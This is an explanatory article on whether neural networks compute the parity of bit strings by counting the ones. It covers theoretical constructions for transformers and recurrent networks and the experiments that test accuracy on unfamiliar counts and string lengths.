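# Do neural networks compute parity by counting the ones? How the hypothesis is tested and what the tests show

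## Parity and the ways a network could compute it

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. For example, 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1. The parity of the bits x1, x2, ..., xT is (x1 + x2 + ... + xT) mod 2, where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. It also equals the exclusive or (XOR) of all the bits, where XOR returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Parity is a convenient test case for studying neural networks because researchers can generate unlimited examples with known answers, and because several quite different procedures compute it.

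Training a network on strings and their parities does not specify how it should compute parity. A natural guess is that it counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd. Researchers have tested that guess mostly by looking at which inputs trained networks get wrong and, less often, by examining the networks' internal workings.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of intermediate units cannot compute parity unless at least one of those units is connected to every input. Later networks can have such units, but parity is still difficult for them to learn.

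### Why parity is hard to learn

Flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity. In 1011, for example, a flip changes the count of ones from 3 to either 2 or 4. Theorists measure this dependence on single bits with average sensitivity, which is the number of positions at which a flip would change the output, averaged over all strings of a given length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, note that parity has the maximum average sensitivity, equal to the length of the string. On strings of 101 bits, this is 101 for parity but only about 8 for the majority function, which tests whether more than half the bits are ones. Majority's value is lower because a single bit seldom decides the outcome.

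Knowing only some of the bits also doesn't help a network predict parity, at least when each bit is an independent fair coin toss. If a network uses 99 bits out of 100, the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so the network scores 50%, the same as if it ignored the input. More generally, the parities of any two different subsets of the bits are uncorrelated, a fact that Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) use in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Training normally works by rewarding small improvements, but using more of the bits doesn't improve the network's accuracy until it uses all of them.

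How hard parity is to learn depends on the type of network. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer whose output depends on many input bits sits at an isolated point in the space of possible weights. On long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights usually makes the output much less sensitive to the input bits, so training has to find a very small region of that space. They point out that recurrent networks fit parity easily and generalize to longer strings.

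The starting weights also affect whether a network learns parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on a simple two-layer network learns the parity of all the bits perfectly if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. If the weights are instead drawn from a bell curve, the network does no better than guessing within any feasible number of steps. The paper also cites an earlier result that learning succeeds when all the first-layer weights start at 1. A unit with those weights adds up its inputs, so the network already has the count before training.

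Attempts to train transformers on parity have had mixed results. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, could not get them to learn it in practice. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, succeeded, with their best training runs exceeding 99% accuracy on fresh strings of 100 bits. The training signal may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their networks to give the parity after every bit, which included easy short cases along with the hard long ones, whereas Chiang and Cholak asked only for the parity of the whole string.

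### The networks

A recurrent network reads the string one bit at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list at every step by the same rule, h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), where h(t) is the hidden state after step t, x(t) is the bit just read, and training determines g. The LSTM is a widely used recurrent network and the usual one in parity experiments.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions at once. It holds one vector of numbers (the activations) for each position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, gives every position a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The network computes the weights from the vectors, and they are positive and sum to 1. The second part, a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms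 each position's vector separately, using the same parameters at every position. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and the MLP does most of the computation that is more complicated than averaging.

If attention spreads its weight evenly over 1011, the result is 3/4, the fraction of ones. Because attention "always averages", as Chiang and Cholak put it, a transformer that counts has to either recover the count from a fraction or work with the fraction directly.

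Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on a sample of strings. If each string is 100 fair coin tosses, all but about two strings in a thousand contain between 35 and 65 ones. A string with 80 ones is therefore out-of-distribution, because strings like it almost never appear in training, although it has the same length and symbols as the training strings. A string of 200 bits is out-of-distribution because of its length.

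### Three algorithms for 1011

Count-then-modulo adds up the bits and takes the remainder after division by 2. For the string 1011, the sum is 3 and the remainder is 1. The sum does not depend on the order of the bits, so a machine that handles them in parallel can compute it in one step. This intermediate result is a number between 0 and the length of the string.

Running parity stores a single bit instead of a count. The bit starts at 0 and flips whenever the network reads a one. On 1011 the stored bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. This is the obvious method for a recurrent network, whose hidden state can hold the bit. A transformer can imitate it, but needs extra layers to do so. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote a version in ALTA, a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights. Each layer passes the stored bit one position to the right,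 so a string of T bits takes T − 1 layers.

A network can also combine the bits in pairs, in a tree. The pairs of 1011 are 10 and 11; their XORs are 1 and 0; the XOR of those two is 1. Every intermediate result is again a single bit, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length, so 4 bits take two rounds and 100 bits take seven. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that learned to compute the parity of 16 bits within strings of 30 this way. In every layer, each position that computes a node of the tree attends to exactly two others, which hold the values it must combine. However, the training procedure steered the transformer toward the tree by starting with the intermediate results written out and removing them level by level. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn the tree, but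 not that it would find the tree without such guidance.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it replaces the T steps of the sequential method with far fewer layers. Count-then-modulo and the tree are both shortcuts in this sense, which does not imply that their answers are wrong. Their construction for count-then-modulo needs only one transformer layer, in which attention forms the sum and the MLP takes it modulo 2. The construction works for strings up to a given length, and the MLP grows with that length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at all lengths.

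This list is not complete. For instance, a network could count the ones within blocks of ten bits and XOR the parities of the counts. It could also memorise every answer for very short strings, but there are more than 10^30 possible strings of 100 bits, too many to memorise. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives a similar list for the related task of tracking objects through a series of swaps. That list also includes a step-by-step method, a fully parallel one and a tree.

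### The counting hypothesis and the logic of its test

Liu and colleagues found that their transformers were nearly perfect on strings like those in training but became less accurate as the share of ones moved away from one half. As "one possible explanation", they suggested that the networks work by "first counting the number of 1s" and then taking that number modulo 2, which would make them less accurate on counts that were rare in training. To test this, they plotted accuracy against the number of ones (an accuracy-by-count curve) and found that accuracy fell at unfamiliar counts. Their theory proves that shortcuts exist, but they say they do not claim that trained networks implement the constructions in the proofs.

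Researchers look at a network's mistakes because its correct answers don't show how it computes parity. Parity is a symmetric function, meaning that rearranging the bits doesn't change its value. For example, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 0111 all have parity 1. There are sixteen strings of four bits but only five possible counts of ones, and the answers for counts 0 to 4 (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) describe the function completely. The answers of a network that always gives the right parity therefore depend only on the count, whether the network counts, flips a stored bit or works through a tree. Shaw and colleagues compiled both running parity and count-then-modulo into transformer weights, and every compiled network scored 100%, so the answers didn't show which method a network used.

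The algorithms can produce different mistakes because each requires the network to learn different things. Running parity needs a table of four entries, one for each combination of stored bit and incoming bit. The string 1011 alone uses three of them (a stored 0 with an incoming 1, a stored 1 with an incoming 0, and a stored 1 with an incoming 1), and any string that starts with 0 uses the fourth. The tree needs the same four entries. Count-then-modulo needs an entry for every count, and ordinary training on 100-bit strings includes almost no strings with 80 ones. Unless the network has learned a rule that extends to new counts, such as "odd and even alternate", its answer at 80 is unpredictable. A network that keeps a running parity has no comparable gap at 80, which is why a drop in the accuracy-by-count curve is evidence for counting.

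The alternative is to examine the network's activations, which may give direct evidence where errors give only indirect evidence, but do not necessarily settle which algorithm the network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on the XOR of two bits, the smallest case of parity. They tried just two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internals perfectly under the standard causal test, each at several places. A network this small allows an exhaustive search for matches, and it is unclear how often the same ambiguity would arise in a larger network that handles 100 bits. Still, if two incompatible algorithms can fit a network that computes one XOR, a single good fit is weak evidence that a network uses the algorithm in question.

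### What "the network counts" can mean

Some of the disagreement about counting comes from the phrase itself, which people use for at least three claims.

The claim that a network counts may mean that its output depends only on the number of ones. This is trivially true of a network that is always right, because parity itself depends only on that number. The claim is informative only where the network makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer for one string of 80 ones and 20 zeros, for example, we can test whether it gives the same answer for every other arrangement of those bits. Passing this test would not establish that the network computes parity by counting, because a network that had mistakenly learned majority (whether most of the bits are ones) would also pass.

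The claim that a network counts the ones may mean that the count can be read from its activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the count from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows little here, because the count is the sum of the bits, and a linear probe with access to every position can read it from the input vectors before the network has computed anything. Attention that averages evenly also produces the fraction of ones, whether or not later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes the general point that the field still has to consider carefully what follows from the presence of information in a network.

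Or it may mean that the network uses the count to produce its answer. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis makes this claim, which is the most demanding of the three. Philosophers make the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. Li and colleagues explain that probing shows that information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one string, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another string, and checks whether the output changes.

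Swapping activations between strings may not show whether a network stores the count or only the parity. Replacing an activation from a string with three ones with one from a string with four should flip the answer in either case, and using one from a string with five should leave it unchanged. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs an intervention that makes sense only for a number, such as pushing the activation step by step through the values for 3, 4, 5 and 6 and checking that the answer alternates.

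## What theory predicts for a network that counts

In count-then-modulo, adding up the bits is much easier than deciding whether the total is odd. Attention can add them easily because averaging is its normal operation. But the odd-or-even answer has to change each time the total rises by one, from 0 to T, and the units of an ordinary MLP have no built-in way to keep alternating. Nearly all the predictions about unfamiliar counts come from the modulo step.

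### Counting with one layer of attention

If every string has the same length T, a network can count the ones simply by giving every position equal attention. The attention output is then c/T, where c is the number of ones. For strings of 4 bits, this is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Each count gives a different value, so the MLP can compute the parity from that value alone.

This fails when lengths vary or when the network has to give the parity after every bit. After t bits, equal weights give the fraction of those bits that are ones. The strings 10 and 1100 both give 1/2, although the first has an odd number of ones and the second an even number. The network has to combine the fraction with information about position to recover the count.

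In Lemma 6, Liu and colleagues do this inside the attention step by putting a padding token in front of the string. The token absorbs part of the attention but adds nothing to the average. At position t, each of the t bits read so far gets a raw weight of 1 and the padding token gets 2T − t, so the raw weights always add up to 2T. (Attention exponentiates its scores, so the position encoding stores the logarithm of 2T − t.) Dividing by this total gives every bit a weight of 1/(2T), so the output is c/(2T), where c is the number of ones so far.

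For the input 1011, T is 4. At the last position, the padding token has a raw weight of 4 and each bit has a raw weight of 1, so attention outputs 3/8. After the first two bits, the padding token has a raw weight of 6 and the output is 1/8. A given count produces the same output at every position, and multiplying that output by 2T gives the count.

The MLP then maps each value to its parity using a memorised table. It uses ReLU units, which compute max(x, 0), written (x)+ below. For each count, four of these units combine into a bump that equals 1 near that count's value and 0 everywhere else. The output layer multiplies each bump by the parity of its count and sums the results. The bumps have flat tops, so errors in the average don't change the output if they are smaller than a quarter of the gap between neighbouring values.

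The whole construction needs one attention head, three numbers per position and an MLP of width 8T, or 800 units for 100 bits. But 200 units would be enough, because even counts should give 0 and only the 50 odd-numbered counts need bumps. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on parity had eight layers with an MLP width of 512, so any one of those layers was wide enough to hold the table.

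If the table has no bump for a count, the network outputs 0 for that count, which means "even". A network built this way and trained on only some of the counts would therefore call all the other counts even, getting the even ones right and the odd ones wrong.

### Encoding the count as 1/(c+1)

Shaw and colleagues wrote a counting program in ALTA that uses no position information. It puts a start token before the string, and attention spreads its weight evenly over the start token and the ones. The start token carries the value 1 and the ones carry 0, so the average is 1/(c+1), where c is the number of ones. For 1011, attention covers four tokens and outputs 1/4. The MLP takes the reciprocal, rounds it to a whole number and subtracts 1, which gives 3.

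Extra zeros leave 1/(c+1) unchanged, so a network with this encoding treats 1011 and 10110000 alike. It can handle strings longer than those in training, as long as training included strings with that many ones. A trained network would probably only approximate this, because attention with finite scores gives every zero some weight. If a zero gets a thousandth of the weight of a one, 500 zeros raise the apparent count by one half, which is enough to make the rounding fail.

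The encoding also crowds large counts together. The gap between the values for c and c + 1 is 1/((c+1)(c+2)), which is 1/2 between counts 0 and 1, 1/2,550 between 49 and 50, and 1/10,100 between 99 and 100. With c/T, the gap in strings of 100 bits is 1/100 at every count, and it shrinks only as the strings get longer.

The two encodings therefore predict different accuracy curves for a network with limited precision. Under 1/(c+1), accuracy should fall at large counts even if training covered them well, whereas under c/T all counts at a given length are equally easy to tell apart. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) regard precision as a general obstacle to parallel solutions of parity. They argue that a transformer has no natural, stable way to compute the parity of arbitrarily large sums, and that a learned sum should not be expected to generalize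 beyond the numbers seen in training.

### Taking the count modulo 2

Suppose the MLP receives the exact count. A ReLU unit outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so adding units together produces a line with bends. Four units are enough for strings of 4 bits:

f(c) = c − 2(c − 1)+ + 2(c − 2)+ − 2(c − 3)+

The first term is also a ReLU unit, since c is never negative. It is the only active term between 0 and 1, so f rises by 1. At c = 1 the second term begins to subtract 2 per step, so f turns downward. The third term turns it up again at 2, and the fourth turns it down at 3. f has no bends after that, so it keeps falling.

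| Count c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Answer (odd if f is above 1/2) | even | odd | even | odd | even | even | even | even | even |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

For strings with 5 or more ones, the network always outputs "even", so it gets every string with 6 or 8 ones right and every string with 5 or 7 ones wrong. Its accuracy alternates between 0% and 100% as the count increases, and averages about 50% over the unfamiliar counts.

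Whatever its weights, a sum of finitely many ReLU units is a straight line beyond its last bend. A straight line crosses a threshold at most once, so the network gives the same answer for all large enough counts. The last bends determine which answer that is. For example, without its fourth term, the formula fits strings of up to 3 bits and then keeps rising, so the network answers "odd" for every count from 3 upward. The same reasoning applies to GELU, the smoother unit in GPT-2 and many other transformers, because it also approaches a straight line on either side of its bend.

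An average of 50% is easy to mistake for guessing. A network that guessed at unfamiliar counts would score about 50% at each of them, whereas the network above scores either 0% or 100%. An experimenter has to plot accuracy at each count separately to tell the two apart. Grouping neighbouring counts hides the alternation between 0% and 100%, and so does averaging over several trained networks if some always answer "even" at unfamiliar counts and others always answer "odd".

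The errors also depend on which counts are missing from training. Suppose training includes strings with 1 and 3 ones but none with 2. Both neighbouring counts are odd, so a network that fits the simplest line through them, a flat one, wrongly answers "odd" at 2. The same happens at any single missing count, odd or even. A network with the bumps of Lemma 6 would answer "even" at 2, which happens to be right. So even among networks that certainly count, the errors depend on how the MLP stores the parities.

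Ordinary test strings would barely reveal any of this. Suppose a network has learned the parities of counts from 35 to 65 and answers "even" for all other counts. On strings of 100 fair coin tosses, it would score roughly 99.9%, because counts outside that range are rare and it gets about half of those strings right. Liu and colleagues explain their transformers' rare mistakes on ordinary strings in a similar way, saying that errors on outlying counts are to be expected if training never includes those counts.

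### Periodic units

The alternation comes from using straight lines to imitate a function that repeats. The cosine of πc is 1 when c is even and −1 when c is odd. Since sin(πc + π/2) = cos(πc), a single sine unit can give the right parity for every whole number c. Liu and colleagues note that periodic units would remove the only part of their general construction whose size has to grow with T.

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied the task of adding m numbers and taking the remainder modulo p. Parity is the case p = 2. They prove that a single network with two sine units and bias terms can give the exact answer for every m. A ReLU network without bias terms needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units, or 25 for the parity of 100 bits.

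A ReLU network without bias terms also cannot compute parity exactly at both an even and an odd string length, however wide it is. The networks in this study receive the number of zeros and the number of ones rather than the string itself. Scaling both numbers by the same factor scales all the outputs equally, so the largest output stays the largest. A string of three ones and a string of four ones must therefore get the same answer, although their parities differ.

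In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths, while ReLU networks fell to chance. Both kinds start from the counts, because the input contains nothing else. A flat accuracy-by-count curve is therefore consistent with counting, and rules out only counting followed by a parity step that fails beyond the training lengths.

The difficulty in learning a periodic unit is that its frequency must be precise. If the frequency is off by half a percent, the unit's phase is off by a quarter of a turn at a count of 100, and the unit no longer separates odd from even. A network could therefore learn the right kind of solution from small counts and still fail at larger ones.

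### Other designs for the parity step

In 1986, long before transformers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a network that computes the parity of N bits by counting the ones. It has N hidden units, and unit i switches on if at least i of the inputs are ones. They found this design by training small networks, whose hidden units ended up working in roughly this way.

Chiang and Cholak restate the design with every input weight set to 1 and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The string 1011 switches on the first three units and leaves the fourth off. The output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With an even number of ones, the contributions cancel. The network has only N of these units, so a count above N would switch them all on and the answer would stay at the parity of N. For N = 4 that is "even", as with the ReLU formula.

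Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a layered network without direct connections from input to output needs at least N hidden units for this task. In July 2026, Peri, Febbe and Fanelli proved in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that N ReLU units are enough. The formula f is essentially their four-bit case with the bends in slightly different positions.

In their proof, every hidden unit receives the same sum of the inputs but has its own bias, so each unit switches on at a different count. The units' outputs at each count from 0 to N, together with a constant, form a square matrix with N + 1 rows. This matrix is invertible, so for any choice of values at the N + 1 counts, including the alternating values of parity, some set of output weights produces them.

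The same argument would work for any other list of values, such as one that alternates correctly up to 65 and has every answer reversed after that. Nothing in the network makes continued alternation more likely, so training on some counts doesn't determine its answers at the others. Having enough units also doesn't guarantee that training finds suitable weights. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on all strings of each length up to 17 bits, and neither learned parity up to the length the proof allows.

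*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-designed network that tells whether a pixel in an image lies inside a closed curve. A line from the pixel to the edge of the image crosses the curve an odd number of times if the pixel is inside and an even number of times if it is outside. For an image N pixels wide, the network's last two layers have 3N/2 filters, so this design, too, gets wider as the largest possible count rises.

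Chiang and Cholak avoid the growth with a two-layer transformer whose weights are the same at every length. Instead of asking whether the count c is odd, it asks whether position c in the string is an odd position. It works as follows:

1. The first attention layer averages the input and gives every position the value c/n, where n is the number of bits plus one for a classification token at position 0.
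2. The first MLP compares c/n with the position's own encoding, i/n. Three ReLU units combine to give 1/n at the position where i = c and 0 at all the others.
3. The second attention layer has two heads, one weighted toward odd positions and one toward even positions. The sign of the difference between them shows which kind of position carries the mark.

For 1011, the mark falls on position 3, so the answer is odd. If the string has no ones, the mark falls on the classification token at position 0, and the answer is even.

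The position encoding also contains the cosine of πi, which alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next. This provides the periodic function that ReLU units lack, and it covers every possible count because a string has at least as many positions as ones. A transformer with ordinary ReLU units can therefore compute parity correctly by counting, whatever the count, at least with weights set by hand. Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

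The construction has two practical drawbacks. The encoding i/n requires the total length at every position. The signal is also very weak. When n is even, the final value is at most 2/n² in size, so at n = 100 the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.005%. Layer normalization can fix the weak signal by rescaling the activations.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues review two constructions from 2025 that remove some of these requirements but add others. Kozachinskiy and Steifer use three layers and a position encoding that does not depend on the length, but every position must be able to attend to all the others. Yang and colleagues use two layers and allow causal masking, where each position attends only to earlier ones, but they rely on hard attention, which standard gradient training cannot handle. The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues needs none of these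 assumptions.

### Depth and width

The MLP of Lemma 6 grows with T, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues use average sensitivity to prove that some such growth is unavoidable in a single layer. The output of an attention head is one weighted sum of the bits divided by another, and an MLP of fixed size can compute only a limited range of functions from a few such ratios. They show that the average sensitivity of the result grows roughly with the square root of the length, apart from logarithmic factors, while the average sensitivity of parity equals the length.

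Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, shows that if the MLP has a single hidden layer and the network separates odd from even by a margin that isn't vanishingly small, the number of heads times the MLP width must grow almost in proportion to the input length. Lemma 6, with one head and a width of 8T, is therefore close to the best that one layer can do. Heads can replace the MLP, but their number must also grow with the input length. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), k heads in a single layer can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

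Computing running parity takes a deep but narrow network. The transformer version by Shaw and colleagues, which uses relative positions, has T − 1 layers but needs only four binary variables per position and seven rules, whatever the input length.

The tree's width does not grow with T either. Liu and colleagues prove this with a version that computes the parity after every bit. In the first layer, each position combines its bit with the one before it. In the second layer, each position combines its result with the result two places back, in the third with the result four places back, and so on. For the input 1011, the four positions hold 1, 1, 1, 0 after the first layer and 1, 1, 0, 1 after the second, which are the correct running parities.

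These figures narrow down how a trained transformer could compute parity. An eight-layer network that handles 100 bits cannot be flipping a stored bit one position per layer, since that would take 99 layers. It could process the bits in blocks, but Liu and colleagues observe that the width would then grow exponentially with the block size unless the network found a shortcut within each block. The tree needs seven layers and count-then-modulo needs one, so both fit within eight. The network's behaviour at unfamiliar counts is more useful than depth for telling these two methods apart.

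### Unseen counts and unseen lengths

Shaw and colleagues derive predictions from what they call a minimal program. They run a program on all the training inputs and delete every rule that no input used. The minimal program is what remains, and they check what it does on new inputs. They reason that the training data cannot determine the parameters that implement an unused rule, even if the training signal includes the program's intermediate values.

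A network that counts and then takes the modulo lacks the rules for any count that training did not include. Whether a network that computes running parity also lacks rules for longer strings depends on how it finds the neighbouring position. With absolute positions, each position has its own encoding, and the network must learn separately which encoding comes before it, so training on 20 bits does not teach the lookup for position 21. With relative positions, "one step to the left" is the same instruction everywhere, so the network has the rules it needs for longer strings. The same reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' tree construction, although Shaw and colleagues did not analyse a tree. Apart from XOR itself, the tree needs only a way to look back 1, 2, 4 or more places.

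Testing these predictions requires varying the count and the length separately. A random string of 200 bits has about 100 ones, so both its length and its count are unfamiliar to a network trained on strings of 100 bits, and either could cause a failure. Appending zeros to a familiar string changes only the length.

The training signal also affects which counts are unfamiliar. The transformers of Liu and colleagues were trained to output the parity after every bit. An ordinary string of 100 bits has about 20 ones in its first 40, so a network that stores the count as in Lemma 6 would have processed a count of 20 many times in training. It should handle a full-length string with 20 ones correctly and fail only at counts above about 65. If accuracy also drops at low counts, the parity step probably depends on something besides the count, such as the position or the fraction of ones.

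The table assumes that the MLPs have no periodic units and that the position encodings do not supply the parity of the count, so it leaves out Chiang and Cholak's design. "Right" means that, if the network has learned the algorithm exactly, training has fixed everything the algorithm needs.

| Algorithm | Layers for T bits | Unseen count, familiar length | Unseen length, familiar count |
|---|---|---|---|
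| Count-then-modulo | 1, with an MLP that widens with T | Right on about half: the network settles on one answer, so accuracy alternates between 0% and 100% | Right if it encodes the count as 1/(c+1); unreliable if it uses c/T or c/(2T), which depend on the length or on position encodings |
| Running parity, absolute positions | T − 1 | Right | Unreliable, because the new positions have untrained encodings |
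| Running parity, relative positions | T − 1 | Right | Right if the network can repeat its layer more times; L layers handle up to L + 1 bits |
| Tree XOR | log2 T, rounded up | Right | With relative positions, right up to 2^L bits for L layers; beyond that the answer ignores the earliest bits. With absolute positions, unreliable |

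## Experiments that vary the number of ones

In 2022, two groups trained transformers on parity and then tested them on strings with unfamiliar numbers of ones. One group left some counts out of training, while the other trained on strings generated by fair coin tosses, in which very low and very high counts are rare. Both found high accuracy at familiar counts and much lower accuracy at unfamiliar counts. Theory predicts this pattern for a network that counts the ones and looks up the parity of the total.

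### Leaving counts out of training

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) LaMDA, a family of Google language models already trained on ordinary text. They used rows of bits, each followed by its parity, and penalised only errors in the parity.

One paper fine-tuned four models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, and tested them on strings of 3 to 40 bits. All four did well at the training lengths and failed on longer strings. Size made little difference, although the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper's main text gives the training lengths as 10 to 21 bits, while its appendix gives 3 to 20. It is therefore unclear whether the models trained on strings shorter than 10 bits, but strings of 30 or 40 bits were longer than the training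 strings in both versions.

Each bit was a fair coin toss, so longer strings also had more ones on average, and this experiment can't show whether the length or the number of ones caused the failures.

To separate length from count, Anil and colleagues then fixed the length at 30 bits and varied the number of ones. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones and the test strings had 1 to 30, with every count in each range equally likely and the ones in random positions. Accuracy was 100% from 10 to 20 ones and about 50% on average at the other counts.

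Memorisation cannot explain the perfect scores, because there are about 155 million 30-bit strings with exactly 15 ones and the whole dataset had only a million strings. The models made no errors on new arrangements of the bits and failed only when the number of ones was new. This is hard to reconcile with running parity, which works the same way for any number of ones.

The 50% average also hides a pattern. In a footnote, Anil and colleagues report that accuracy at unfamiliar counts switched periodically between 0% and nearly 100%. They explain that the models tended to output 0 or 1 depending on whether the string had many more zeros or many more ones, presumably 0 for mostly zeros and 1 for mostly ones. A model that followed this rule exactly would be right at 2, 4, 6 and 8 ones and at 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29. That is 9 of the 19 unfamiliar counts, or 47%, about the same accuracy as random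 guessing even though the model follows a fixed rule.

A ReLU network that counts should settle on a single answer on each side of the training range, but the particular answers the LaMDA models gave fit the counting hypothesis less well. The training range runs from 10 to 20 ones, and both endpoints are even. If the network's output zigzags between "even" and "odd" within that range and continues in a straight line beyond each end, the network should answer "even" on both sides. The LaMDA models apparently answered "odd" when most of the bits were ones. Either their parity step had another bend somewhere above 20, or something besides the count determined the answer there.

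Anil and colleagues infer that the models were "counting the number of ones in the input, and then thresholding the output". They do not find this surprising, since attention is well suited to pooling information from many positions. However, a single threshold would only divide the counts into low and high, so a model that used one would be right about half the time between 10 and 20 ones. To be right at all eleven training counts, it would need ten thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring counts, as in the old design by Rumelhart and colleagues. Anil and colleagues also base their inference on accuracy alone and did not measure a count inside the models.

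In the same paper, Anil and colleagues also compared models with the same architecture, the same training data and roughly the same loss on familiar lengths. Changing the learning rate or batch size was enough to produce very different accuracy on unfamiliar lengths. The training data therefore did not determine how the models behaved on those lengths, so a curve plotted from a single model may reflect a peculiarity of that training run.

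### Training on fair coin tosses

Liu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on strings of 100 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, generating new strings throughout training. The networks resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 and 16 layers, with eight attention heads per layer. The networks had to give the parity after every bit and were scored on the share of their 100 answers that were correct. Liu and colleagues trained 20 networks at each depth and reported the best and median scores.

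| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 runs | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median of 20 runs | 83.0% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 98.3% | 86.4% | 99.3% |

The gap between the rows shows how unreliable training was. Adding layers helped, but not steadily. The median was 56.4% with one layer, 98.3% with 11 and 86.4% with 12. Because the score covers every position, a network that is always right for the first 66 bits and guesses at the remaining 34 scores 83%, the same as one that is right 83% of the time at every position.

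The best two-layer network scores 99.8%, which is higher than it could score by combining bits in a tree. With two layers, a tree that combines values in pairs would cover only four bits. If each of the eight heads always attended to one fixed position, a position could combine nine bits after the first layer (its own and eight others) and 81 after the second. The network would then have to guess at the last 19 positions and would score about 90.5%. The heads must therefore do something else, probably averaging over many positions at once. Averaging is the first step of count-then-modulo, although a network could also average within blocks and combine the results.

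To look for counting more directly, Liu and colleagues changed the test strings in two ways. In one test, they kept the length fixed and varied the probability of each bit being a one from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the other, they set the exact number of ones and placed them uniformly at random in the string. The main text describes the networks as those from the 100-bit experiments, but the appendix describes networks trained on 40 bits and gives results averaged over 25 of them.

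A string of 40 fair coin tosses usually has close to 20 ones, and about 96% of such strings have between 14 and 26. Roughly one string in 900 has 10 ones or fewer, and fewer than one in a million has 5 or fewer. Liu and colleagues used between 600,000 and 5 million training strings, depending on the task. Training sets of that size would contain several hundred or more strings with at most 10 ones, but hardly any with at most 5. Training examples become gradually rarer as the count moves away from 20, whereas in the experiment with LaMDA they stopped abruptly at counts of 10 and 20.

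Accuracy fell sharply as the probability of a one moved away from one half, and also fell as the number of ones moved away from the number expected in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the results agree with the counting hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues also found that the networks did worse at low counts than at high ones, which a simple version of the hypothesis doesn't predict. A network that used only the count should have handled low counts easily, because they occur near the start of every training string. They suggest that the networks had learned to associate low counts with early positions, so 5 ones at position 40 was unfamiliar, unlike 5 ones at position 10. When they trained networks with randomly shifted position numbers, which weakened the association, accuracy at low counts improved significantly.

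This experiment supports the idea that position affected the parity step, so the networks probably didn't compute a clean count of the kind in Lemma 6. An association between count and position explains why low counts were hard, but it doesn't explain why they were harder than high counts, because with fair coin tosses, 35 ones in 40 bits is exactly as rare as 5.

### Networks that store a single bit

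Liu and colleagues also tested LSTMs, which are recurrent networks. A small LSTM with one layer and 128 hidden units was perfectly accurate at every probability of a one, and on strings of up to 128 bits after training on 40. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply at new lengths. The LSTM's results rule out two explanations for the transformers' failures: that strings with few or many ones are inherently harder, and that ordinary training strings contain too little information to learn a rule that works on them.

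But an LSTM differs from a transformer in many ways, so Liu and colleagues also changed how a transformer learns the task. They placed the correct running parity after each bit in the training input, a technique called a scratchpad or chain of thought. For 1011, the input becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where the odd-numbered symbols are the original bits and the others are running parities. The network must then output the final parity, 1. During testing, it receives only the bits and fills in the running parities itself, using each one as input for the next step.

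The transformer also had a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. At each step, the network needs the newest bit and the parity just before it, so the bias steers it toward flipping a stored bit. The transformer stayed accurate as the probability of a one changed.

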